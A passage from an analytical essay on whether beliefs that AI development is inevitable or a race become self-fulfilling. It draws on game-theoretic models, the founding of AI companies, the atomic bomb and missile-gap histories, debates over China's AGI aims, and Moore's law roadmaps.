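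Suppose a law, a scandal or a growing doubt that the technology is coming at all makes the firms less willing, and each one's chance of stepping in drops to 5%. The chance of replacement falls to 37%, and one firm's restraint avoids about 65 units in expectation instead of 14.5. Real competitors don't decide independently, which makes the point more important, because the same news or belief can change all their minds together. If each firm is willing mainly because it expects the others to go ahead, belief in the replacement argument helps make it true.

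This gives all the firms a reason to want an agreement or a law, but still no reason to stop alone while the others are willing to build, for much the same reason that Lyons gave.

Matthew Barnett, one of the founders of Mechanize, doubts that AI companies are stuck in this way. In a comment on Nate Sharpe's *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?* (2025), an essay against inevitability, he argued that extinction would kill the builders too, so no company can take the benefits and leave others with the danger. He thinks companies build because they judge the risk worth taking, and that they disagree with critics about facts. If so, a competitor dropping out wouldn't make them much less willing to build. But people inside the companies describe strong pressure from rivals. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) writes that competition pushes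 every frontier company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe.

### The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would receive startup-like pay. OpenAI launched that December. The email became public through the later lawsuit between the two men. It is reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* and at the start of the compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

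Altman moved from the question of whether AI would ever exist to the question of who should build it first, without estimating how soon Google would succeed or how a second competitor would affect Google's pace. The email is better evidence of sincere belief than a press release would be, though it was also a pitch to a potential funder. Scott Alexander (2026) points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the leaders of AI companies were warning of the danger before they had companies, and in many cases before they worked in the industry. That makes it hard to dismiss their fear as marketing, but it doesn't show that they were right to respond by building AI themselves.

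Musk distrusted DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes him writing in 2016 that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news. According to a timeline OpenAI published, Altman proposed in November 2015 that the bylaws should require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. The stronger form of the argument depends on a new entrant differing from its rivals in such ways, because one that behaves like everyone else can't claim to be the better builder.

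Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2023, the company argued that safety researchers need to work with the most capable models, since some dangers may appear only in them. It has since called its strategy a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier. After leaving Anthropic, Shaya Zarkesh wrote in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that the company was founded on a sincere belief that the world would be better off if the people developing AGI understood its risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them.

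Musk acted on similar reasoning again when he started xAI. He had hoped that OpenAI would be a counterweight to Google, but he left a few years later and complained about what it had become, and by 2023 xAI was offering a rival to ChatGPT (Fortune, 2023). Hagy (2023) observed that Musk and Altman agreed that AI could wipe out humanity and were racing each other to build a safe version. By then, distrust of existing AI companies had helped to produce three new competitors, and none of the distrusted companies had stopped developing AI.

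### Whether the newcomers added speed

Google's behaviour before and after ChatGPT is some of the best evidence on this. Google had shown a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but not released it widely, partly because managers worried that a chatbot's mistakes would damage the company's reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had redirected teams to work on AI. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, and in April it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain.

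Google already had the technology, so the public would probably have got a capable chatbot without OpenAI. But Google had been holding back from releasing one, and it stopped holding back soon after OpenAI went ahead. OpenAI therefore seems to have made Google release a chatbot sooner and work more urgently on the next one. If Drago is right that ChatGPT set off the investment boom, it also brought money to the whole field. Nobody knows how long Google would have waited otherwise, so OpenAI could have sped up the release by anything from a few months to several years.

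Anthropic's conduct in the same period is a small test of whether one company's restraint makes a difference. Anthropic says it trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT about half a year later, and Anthropic began offering Claude to customers in March 2023. As the replacement argument predicts, Anthropic's restraint did not keep chatbots from the public. It may have delayed the rush by some months, about as long as the delay in the worked example.

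Zarkesh is no longer confident that the world is better off because Anthropic exists. In Zarkesh's account, the company was at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable. It then tried to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to think it should push towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic sped up the race by advancing the frontier, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and helping Chinese companies through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The letter does not measure this acceleration, but the drift it describes is likely in a company that thinks it does good by staying ahead. Zarkesh adds that such a company has an incentive to think badly of its competitors, because a kinder view of them would weaken the case for its own work.

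In the companies' defence, a company at the frontier can do things that an outsider can't. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with valuable safety research, precedents for transparency, work on regulation and, more recently, letting in outside evaluators and delaying a training run. If rivals would have been nearly as fast, as Amodei claims, Anthropic gained this influence while speeding up AI development only a little. But the influence depends on other people's trust, and Beatrice Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) describes the company, now public and worth about $1 trillion, as losing allies in the safety movement that helped to create it.

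Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of AI, made an international version of the defence in the comments on Sharpe's essay. He argued that if the United States slows down without an agreement that holds, its lead over China will shrink, and it will have less time to be careful when care matters most. Another commenter, Larks, suggested three ways this might not happen. China might gain a lead so large that it had more time to be careful than anyone had before. It might pause too, because it felt less need to hurry. Or its progress might slow because it had been copying American models and smuggling in American chips. Shulman saw some truth in the last possibility but still expected the gap to close.

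### Whether careful staff should leave

Employees face the same argument. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In a thread announcing his resignation, Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly", so they feel they must build the technology themselves. He asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

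A month later, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) appealed directly to staff in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He granted that they had real reasons to stay, including access to far more information and resources than the public has. But he argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, and that no company or country was ready to build AI safely. He also rejected each American company's claim that it alone would use the technology morally. At most one company can be right about that, and employees are badly placed to judge whether it is theirs. Bengio had his own interest in the matter, because he was recruiting for his nonprofit, LawZero, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. Yet in Glover's terms the money also strengthens his case, because people who leave can find useful work elsewhere.

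The obvious reply is that companies would replace careful staff with less careful ones, so the same models would arrive at nearly the same time with worse safeguards. This is a better defence for safety staff, if the company listens to them, than for people who make models more capable. When someone in the second group leaves, safety loses little unless that person also argued for caution inside the company. A careless successor could do more damage in a job like the one described in Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), which was to help design Claude's character.

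In November 2026 critics of the companies argued over whether to make quitting their main demand. Alexander supported a global pause but opposed a campaign focused on getting people to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. Mowshowitz replied in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that quitting while raising the alarm obviously works. He added that the two positions differed less in practice than they might appear to.

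Coxon's resignation gives some support to the claim that quitting works. Glover thought a refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell could matter enormously, but that most people attract far less attention, and Coxon did not have Russell's fame. Still, key people who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). Benton, who had already left, wrote that the resignation prompted a fuller public explanation, and Bengio quoted Coxon in his appeal.

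Nathan Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, attributes much of the attention Coxon's resignation received to timing. Others had given similar warnings for years without much notice, but incidents and breakthroughs in 2026 had made the public readier to listen. The next researcher to quit may not find such an audience. Anthropic could probably hire someone else to do Coxon's pretraining work, but the replacement would not have given his warning.

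## Races in which each side acts on its belief about the other

In a race between two countries or companies, each side's plans usually depend on what it expects the other to do, whereas the replacement argument treats other people's plans as fixed. Both sides can end up building something neither wanted because each expected, correctly, that the other would build it. Whether beliefs can cause this depends on what each side stands to gain and lose, and a small model makes the conditions precise.

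### Waiting and building

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to build a technology or wait, without knowing the other's decision. The letters in the table stand for one country's payoffs, where higher is better.

| | The rival waits | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| The country waits | *a* | *c* |
| The country builds | *b* | *d* |

If *p* is the country's estimate of the chance that its rival builds, waiting is worth (1 − *p*)*a* + *pc* on average and building is worth (1 − *p*)*b* + *pd*. Building therefore pays when

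*p*(*d* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*).

The left side is the loss the country avoids by building if its rival also builds, multiplied by the probability that the rival builds. The right side is the loss it suffers by building if the rival would have waited.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by building whether its rival holds back (*b* > *a*) or builds (*d* > *c*). It will therefore build whatever the value of *p*, although both countries would rather both hold back (*a*) than both build (*d*). Even proof that the rival had stopped wouldn't change its choice. False beliefs about the rival therefore can't cause the race, because true beliefs would lead to it as well.

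In an assurance game *d* is still greater than *c*, but *a* is greater than *b*, so the country prefers to wait if its rival waits. Building pays only if *p* is above a threshold:

*p*\* = (*a* − *b*) / ((*a* − *b*) + (*d* − *c*)).

With *a* = 10, *b* = 8, *c* = 0 and *d* = 3, the threshold is 2/(2 + 3), or 0.4. A country that thinks its rival has a 30% chance of building expects 7 from waiting and 6.5 from building, so it waits. At 50% it expects 5 from waiting and 5.5 from building, so it builds. Two countries that both start at 30% will both wait and get 10 each. If an alarming but false report raises both estimates to 50%, they will both build, get 3 each, and conclude that the report was right. Even if only one country believes the report and starts building, the other will notice and start too, like the nations in Merton's example that arm because each expects war.

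If *a* > *b* and *c* > *d*, waiting is better whatever the rival does. A rival's project may be terrible news, but it is no reason to start another one. (In the remaining combination, building pays only if the rival waits. A country that expects its rival to build then holds back, so the fear of a race tends to prevent one.)

### How the danger of AI changes the game

The AI researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, describes three versions of a race. In the first, weapons cost 1 unit to build, and a country that is armed when its rival isn't takes all 10 units of the rival's wealth. That makes *a* = 0, *b* = 9, *c* = −10 and *d* = −1, a prisoner's dilemma. In the second, building AI is certain to destroy everything both sides own, so neither side has a reason to build, even if the other is about to. In the third, there is a 50% chance of destruction, and otherwise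 the payoffs are those of the first version. Building alone is then worth −1, waiting while the other builds −10, and building together −6. This is an assurance game with a threshold of 0.2.

The same figures give the result for any other chance of destruction, *q*. Building alone is worth 9 − 20*q* and building together is worth −1 − 10*q*, so the game changes when *q* reaches 45% and again when it reaches 90%.

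| Chance that building destroys everything | Kind of game | Building pays if the rival's chance of building is above |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Prisoner's dilemma | 0% (it always pays) |
| 50% | Assurance game | 20% |
| 60% | Assurance game | 50% |
| 80% | Assurance game | 87.5% |
| 95% | Waiting is always better | (it never pays) |

Grace stresses that the numbers are made up. With them, extinction is also no worse than being robbed, which makes racing look better than it should. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, drops that assumption. In its model, where *q* is the chance of doom, a prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game once doom is more than (1 − *q*)/*q* times as bad as winning is good. If the chance of doom is 10%, the threshold is 9 times as bad, and if the chance is 1%, it is 99 times. The essay considers it plausible that the loss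 of all human control over the future would be more than 99 times as bad as winning is good.

Hunter Ash argued that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but that building superintelligence is the same act as using it. He added that a country that waits can't retaliate once its rival's AI is running, and concluded that restraint makes no sense unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. An essay replying to Ash argues that this conclusion holds only if doom is no worse than winning is good.

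That answer is correct, but two countries that have left the prisoner's dilemma can still end up racing. In the essay's model, if doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good and its chance is 11%, both countries would prefer to wait, but each will race if it puts the chance that the other is cheating above a threshold of about 10%. A one-in-eight suspicion would be enough. At a 20% chance of doom, the threshold rises to 56%. The essay notes that Ash's fear of losing can't turn an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does lower the threshold. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, the threshold falls from 56% to 29%.

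The people deciding may also have different payoffs from everyone else. A commenter on the essay pointed out that someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing could see winning as the difference between dying and living almost for ever. Grace wrote in TIME that most people hardly care whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune may care a great deal. A country might therefore be better off waiting even if the companies inside it are in a prisoner's dilemma.

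In all these models, coming second is very bad. Scott Alexander doubts this assumption in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. Somebody was first with electricity, cars and computers, but every developed country soon had them and the balance of power hardly changed. If AI is like that, a country two years behind has slightly worse AI. Nuclear weapons were different because there was no slightly worse version a rival could use instead. Alexander thinks AI would resemble them only if a model improved itself so quickly that a six-month lead turned into a lead of centuries. But its makers would then have no time to check that it was still doing what they wanted, so the one case in which the race matters is also the most dangerous. Lawfare adds that knowledge about AI leaks so easily that racing ahead often speeds up rivals, which would further reduce the benefit of building alone.

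If Alexander is right about ordinary AI, the race to build it isn't a prisoner's dilemma either. Countries would build it because it is useful, as they did with electricity, and would not prefer a world without it. His argument is weaker for the cases in between. A country could gain a few years of superiority in cyberattacks or weapons design from an AI that its makers still controlled. Building it would then be fairly safe and the fear of losing would be reasonable, which together produce a prisoner's dilemma.

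People who consider AI useful and safe have little reason to wait, whatever their rivals do, and those who think it would almost certainly kill everyone have no reason to build it. Beliefs about rivals matter most to people between these two groups, who take both the danger and the prize seriously, as many leaders of AI companies do. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* also places Washington and Beijing in this middle group, in a "suicide region" where both know that the technology is unsafe but are even more afraid that the other will get it first. If that is an assurance game, the fear would go away once each side could see that the other had stopped.

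The fact that people are racing doesn't show that winning would benefit them. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, though nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The cities may be wrong to think that the winner will be better off.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, try to show that the usual case for an American race to superintelligence defeats itself. That case assumes that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a military advantage decisive enough to overcome even nuclear deterrence. If so, they argue, China or Russia would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more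 likely to end in war. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be a mortal threat to its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to overthrow their own democracy.

Victory is therefore worth much less than it seems, and Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, with the payoffs ordered to match their text, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should race only if it is at least about 89% sure that its rival is racing. Inspectors could miss quite a lot of cheating before either side had reason to abandon an agreement.

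In another example from the same paper, the United States is about to finish a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, and it considers a Chinese superintelligence just as bad as losing control of its own. It builds, because 10% is less than 20%. If it had put the chance of a Chinese superintelligence at 5%, it would have waited. The decision therefore depends on an estimate of another government's plans, a kind of estimate that intelligence agencies often get wrong.

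The paper is most persuasive about war and loss of control, since these would harm the people who chose to race as well as everyone else. The danger to democracy is less of a deterrent, because a leader who would personally command the superintelligence might welcome a weaker democracy. Katzke and Futerman seem optimistic about inspection. They argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and that no economy would depend on it yet. But companies sell their most capable models to the public, so a superintelligence project could look much like an ordinary commercial one for most of its course.

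*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one country can be ahead. It assumes that racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe and varies how bad each side thinks the catastrophe would be. The temptation to race is greatest when the countries are almost level. A country with a large lead may prefer to pause, since it will probably win anyway, while the other races because it sees a small chance to overtake. For both to pause, the follower has to become more afraid of the technology, and reassuring the leader doesn't help.

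Roussel and colleagues also find that countries race more readily when they are confident that superintelligence can be built. If neither country is sure, a pause looks better because a sprint may gain nothing. Belief in inevitability could therefore encourage a race, because each country would expect its rival to build superintelligence and would think there is something to win.

### How much safety a racing team gives up

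A race can also change how carefully people build. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that have all decided to build AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety precautions between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A number *e*, for enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. A team with an *e* of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an *e* of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

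If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, the chance of disaster among *n* teams is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. With *μ* = 1 and full enmity, the chance is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and cuts it to 60% for five. In this model, a new company that joins the race because it distrusts the others therefore increases the danger, unless it is much more careful than they are.

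Knowing more about the competition usually raises the risk of disaster. For two teams with full enmity and *μ* = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that learns that a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Extra teams reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for a lot, because the winner is then likely to be a strong team that didn't need to cut corners.

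This need not contradict Katzke and Futerman, who want each side to know more about the other, because the two arguments concern different information. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* can't choose to stop, so they can learn only how close the race is. In an assurance game, the useful information is whether the rival is building at all. An inspection that revealed how advanced a rival's models were, without showing that the rival had stopped improving them, could do more harm than good.

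### The German bomb

The atomic bomb is a test of the model, because its builders learned before they finished that their rival had hardly started. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written with the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that such bombs might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. It was reasonable to fear a German bomb, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission the previous winter and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists.

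In 1942, however, the German army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the research. The scientists carried on with a reactor but never got it to work. The United States spent about $2 billion on its bomb, roughly a thousand times what Germany is usually thought to have spent. British intelligence had concluded by early 1944 that the Germans were doing no large-scale work. That November, an American mission following the Allied armies found papers in Strasbourg that confirmed this. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, later recalled that when he told an army officer the Americans now wouldn't need to use their own bomb, the officer replied that if they had one, they would use it.

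Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the atomic bomb project only to deter Hitler. When he heard late in 1944 that the Germans had given up their own bomb project, he asked to leave, and he was gone by Christmas. He is usually described as the only scientist to quit the project for reasons of conscience. In a 1985 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he recalled asking colleagues why they stayed. Most often they said they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared for their careers. Robert Wilson, who led one of the laboratory's divisions, said decades later that he couldn't understand why he hadn't left when Germany surrendered, and that people there hadn't been considering it.

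For Rotblat, the bomb was an assurance game. He would build if Germany was building and preferred to stop if it wasn't. The project as a whole continued as if building was worthwhile in either case. The payoffs had changed since it began, so fear of Germany need not have been a pretext from the start. In 1942 the Americans had to decide whether to divert enormous resources from the rest of the war. By the end of 1944 they had spent most of the money, Japan was still fighting, and some officials were thinking about the Soviet Union. Rotblat remembered General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. A false belief about Germany seems to have led the Americans to start the project on that scale, and other motives were enough for them to finish it.

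The bomb would almost certainly have come some day without that belief. Physicists everywhere knew about fission by 1939, and Britain, the Soviet Union and Japan all looked into weapons. But the United States probably wouldn't have had one by July 1945 if its leaders had known in 1941 how little Germany would do. The false belief didn't lead Germany to build a bomb, because the Germans didn't know how far the Americans had got. The Soviets had better information, partly because Western scientists had stopped publishing on fission to keep their results from Germany. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that the papers had stopped and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

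### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, many Americans believed that the Soviets would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Official estimates supported this belief.

| Source | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| American estimate of August 1958, for 1960 | 100 |
| The same estimate, for 1961 or 1962 | 500 |
| American estimate of September 1961, for that time | 10 to 25 |
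| Most later counts, for 1961 | 4 |

The 1958 figures were estimates of how many missiles the Soviets could build if they tried, but many readers took them as a forecast. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, but his first missile was so cumbersome that he chose to wait for better ones. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the gap was in America's favour.

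Kennedy's government sped up its missile programmes anyway, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. The satellites could photograph only existing missiles, whereas an American missile ordered in 1961 had to match whatever the Soviets would have several years later. The build-up may therefore have reflected uncertainty about future Soviet forces rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which good news about the rival changes nothing. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in a 1967 speech that with more accurate information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal. He was defending his own decisions, though, and the air force and Congress had also pressed hard for more missiles.

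By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States, so the gap that Americans had feared appeared about ten years later than they expected. The American build-up was probably one reason. But Soviet generals wanted a large force in any case, so the mistaken American fear was at most partly self-fulfilling.

Both of these histories involve overestimates, but American intelligence also underestimated the Soviet Union. In September 1949 the CIA still thought the first Soviet atomic bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, but the Soviets had tested one the month before. A government that remembers such surprises will tend to assume the worst about its rivals, and in an assurance game that may be enough to start a race.

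### Whether China was racing toward general AI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, thinks Americans have made a similar mistake about China. The main claim of his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), is that the story of America and China racing to dominate the world through AI began as a fiction and in important ways still is one. He argues that two countries are in a race only if both are trying to win, and that the companies racing to build AGI are mostly American and competing with one another.

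He and the researcher Kristy Loke set out some of the evidence in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (The Wire China, 2025). Most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, its leaders had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of a huge state project to build it. The government mainly wanted businesses to use AI so that the economy would depend less on cheap exports. Kyle Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee much the same in April of that year.

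Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article based on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, adds that China's main plan for spreading AI through the economy, called AI+, never mentions AGI. Beijing also had not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a serious national attempt at AGI would probably require. The Chinese AI company Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Four American companies announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*.

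Matthew Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, reads the Chinese documents very differently. The national plan of 2017 already listed general AI among its research subjects. In 2020 Beijing's city government and the science ministry backed a new institute for general AI, and in 2023 the city adopted measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI". In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo to seize the advantage in AI. Johnson argues that spreading AI through the economy and pushing the frontier are parts of one strategy, so evidence that China is doing the first is not evidence against its doing the second. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also argues that China's government shares the goal of AGI and is in a race for it.

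Johnson is right that a government can do both, and the institute and the city measures are evidence of interest. But he goes too far when he says the AI+ plan "effectively designated applied AGI" as a national benchmark. The plan doesn't use the term. The Chinese phrase for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, so some of the older documents may refer to something much more modest. The papers Johnson cites show what officials wanted to encourage, but not that they were spending anything like what the American companies were.

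Zilan Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, takes a middle position, calling Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". In its five-year plan of March 2026, China says it will explore ways to develop AGI and lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models, so the phrase can no longer be dismissed as a translation problem. Many leading Chinese scientists expect AGI to need a body that learns from the physical world. That view suits a country with many factories and too few advanced chips, and it implies a slower path than the American companies expect.

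Qian also warns against judging China by whether its officials and companies talk about AGI. MiniMax, a company with a reputation for caring only about products, reported in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. A state-backed institute in Shanghai described a system that had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither presented its results as recursive self-improvement, though American companies might have. Some Chinese executives are open about their aims. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

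Evidence up to August 2026 suggests that China had no state project to reach AGI first, but several of its companies were trying to build AGI and the government was becoming more interested in it. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, on that summer's World AI Conference in Shanghai, mentions reports that Beijing was considering limits on exporting China's most advanced models. The government would have less reason to limit these exports if it saw AI only as a tool for the country's factories.

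Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about China's aims, China might not stop if the United States did. The *p* in the model is the chance that China builds, and a country with no plan to be first can still build superintelligence a few years later by following its usual path. His evidence mainly shows that the United States had more time than the talk of a race suggested, and that a pause of some months would probably not have given China the lead. It is less relevant to the American companies, each of which knows that the others are building.

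Ó hÉigeartaigh worries more that the fiction could be self-fulfilling. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports on a group of essays from Cambridge that make the same point. Some events suggest how this might happen. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips, partly because officials believed that whoever reached AGI first would dominate permanently. In the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that the new American AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made it much harder for people in China to argue for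 safety measures.

One remark at a meeting is weak evidence about a government. China's growing interest in AGI also has other explanations, including the success of its own company DeepSeek and the rapid progress of AI, which would have impressed Beijing even if nobody in Washington had spoken of a race. But the chip controls did real harm that China could see, and American officials imposed them partly because of a belief about China that was mostly wrong at the time.

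## Forecasts that an industry adopts as targets

A forecast can start a race even if nobody misjudges a rival. Suppose a respected engineer predicts that computer chips will hold twice as many transistors in two years. Toolmakers start designing machines for that date, software companies write programs that need such chips, and a chipmaker that had planned to take three years has to hurry. The industry is now treating the prediction as a deadline, and if it meets that deadline, the engineer will appear to have been right.

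### How promises become requirements

Sociologists call the study of this process the sociology of expectations. Van Lente's *Promising technology* (1993), a Dutch thesis and one of the field's early works, argues that people turn promises into requirements. A chemist might say that a new membrane could separate gases cheaply. To get funding, she has to say how cheaply and by when, and those figures go into a research plan. Once a company has hired staff and told customers about the plan, everyone involved, including her, is committed to the figures. Van Lente studied a research project at the chemical company AKZO, where expectations shaped the agenda and also protected the project. He and Arie Rip later described an accepted promise as a structure that doesn't exist yet but that people already act to fill in. Van Lente and colleagues write that expectations attract allies and help in "building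 mutually binding obligations and agendas" (quoted in Nerlich's *Promises, promises, promises*, 2017).

A promise can attract money and allies and still fail. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, interviewed people involved in transplanting animal organs into humans. In the early 1990s a leading British company expected to start clinical trials in 1996. Ten years later, surgeons and researchers looked back on the optimism as naive. No living patient received a gene-edited pig kidney until 2024. Brown and Michael found that people close to the research tended to be less certain about it than people who hoped to use the results, although scientists raising money could sound very certain. They point out that founders can profit from an early rise in the share price, while investors and patients bear most of the later disappointment.

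*How and Why Theories Matter* (Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton, 2009) lists the conditions a theory needs to fulfil itself. People must know about the theory, be free to act on it, and rearrange their work or equipment to fit it, and its supporters must have the power to make that happen. These conditions rule out theories about planets and chemical reactions. Technology is a mixed case, because people decide how much to spend on chips but can't change how silicon behaves.

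### Moore's law before anyone planned around it

Gordon Moore was head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor when a magazine asked him in 1965 to predict the next ten years. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, Fairchild was about to release a chip with roughly 64 components. Moore saw that the number had been doubling every year and forecast that ten more doublings would bring it to about 65,000 by 1975.

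Moore's reasoning was economic. Packing more components onto a chip makes each one cheaper, until defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. As manufacturing improved, the lowest cost per component came at higher densities. The forecast proved quite accurate, and in 1975 he predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years. Many later accounts give eighteen months, but Mollick (2006) reports in *Establishing Moore's Law* that nobody he asked could say where that figure came from.

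Moore's forecast is very unlikely to have fulfilled itself in those years. Moore told Mollick about the 1975 version, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it". He also had inside knowledge, since the last point on his 1965 graph was a Fairchild product that had not yet gone on sale.

The trend also looked smoother than it was. Moore left the chips of 1965 to 1968 off his later graph because none came close to the technical limit. In 1977 his business partner Robert Noyce used the same graph in two widely read articles without explaining the gap, and readers saw what looked like almost twenty years of unbroken progress. Joly (2010) observes in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* that calling such a trend a "law" suggests that nobody can escape it.

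In the early 1980s, competition pushed chipmakers to keep pace with Moore's law. Between 1976 and 1979, the Japanese government had paid 40% of the cost of a joint research programme for five electronics companies. Most American companies then tried ambitious new methods for the next generation of memory chips, which held 64 kilobits, and ran into delays. Mollick argues that a few years earlier, such delays would have made the whole generation late. Instead, Japanese companies improved their existing designs, reached the market almost two years ahead and took control of it. A company that fell behind now lost its customers, whether or not it knew of Moore's law. Mollick plotted 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that their density doubled about every 26 months.

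### The roadmaps

The forecast became an explicit target in the 1990s. In 1994 the American industry association published a roadmap that covered the years to 2010 and named the continuation of Moore's law as "a central assumption". It gave dates for the feature sizes and memory capacities that manufacturers would need. By the end of the decade, the roadmap had become international.

Chipmakers needed shared dates because no company makes a chip alone. One supplier builds the machine that prints the circuit, another makes the light-sensitive chemicals, and others make the masks and measuring instruments. A toolmaker three years early has no buyers because the other parts aren't ready, and a late one may lose the sale. The historian Cyrus Mody writes in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* that the roadmap gave all these organisations a target, even though they couldn't see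 everything the others were doing. He thinks even chief executives were largely locked in, because they believed their competitors and partners were.

Moore called his law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" in a 1996 interview that Schaller (1996) quotes in *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"*. The physicist and engineer Carver Mead said that Moore "gave us permission to believe that it would keep going". Some researchers then calculated that it could, which encouraged others. These people understood how their belief sustained the trend, so by Biggs's definition the roadmap was closer to a convention, like driving on the left, than to a prophecy.

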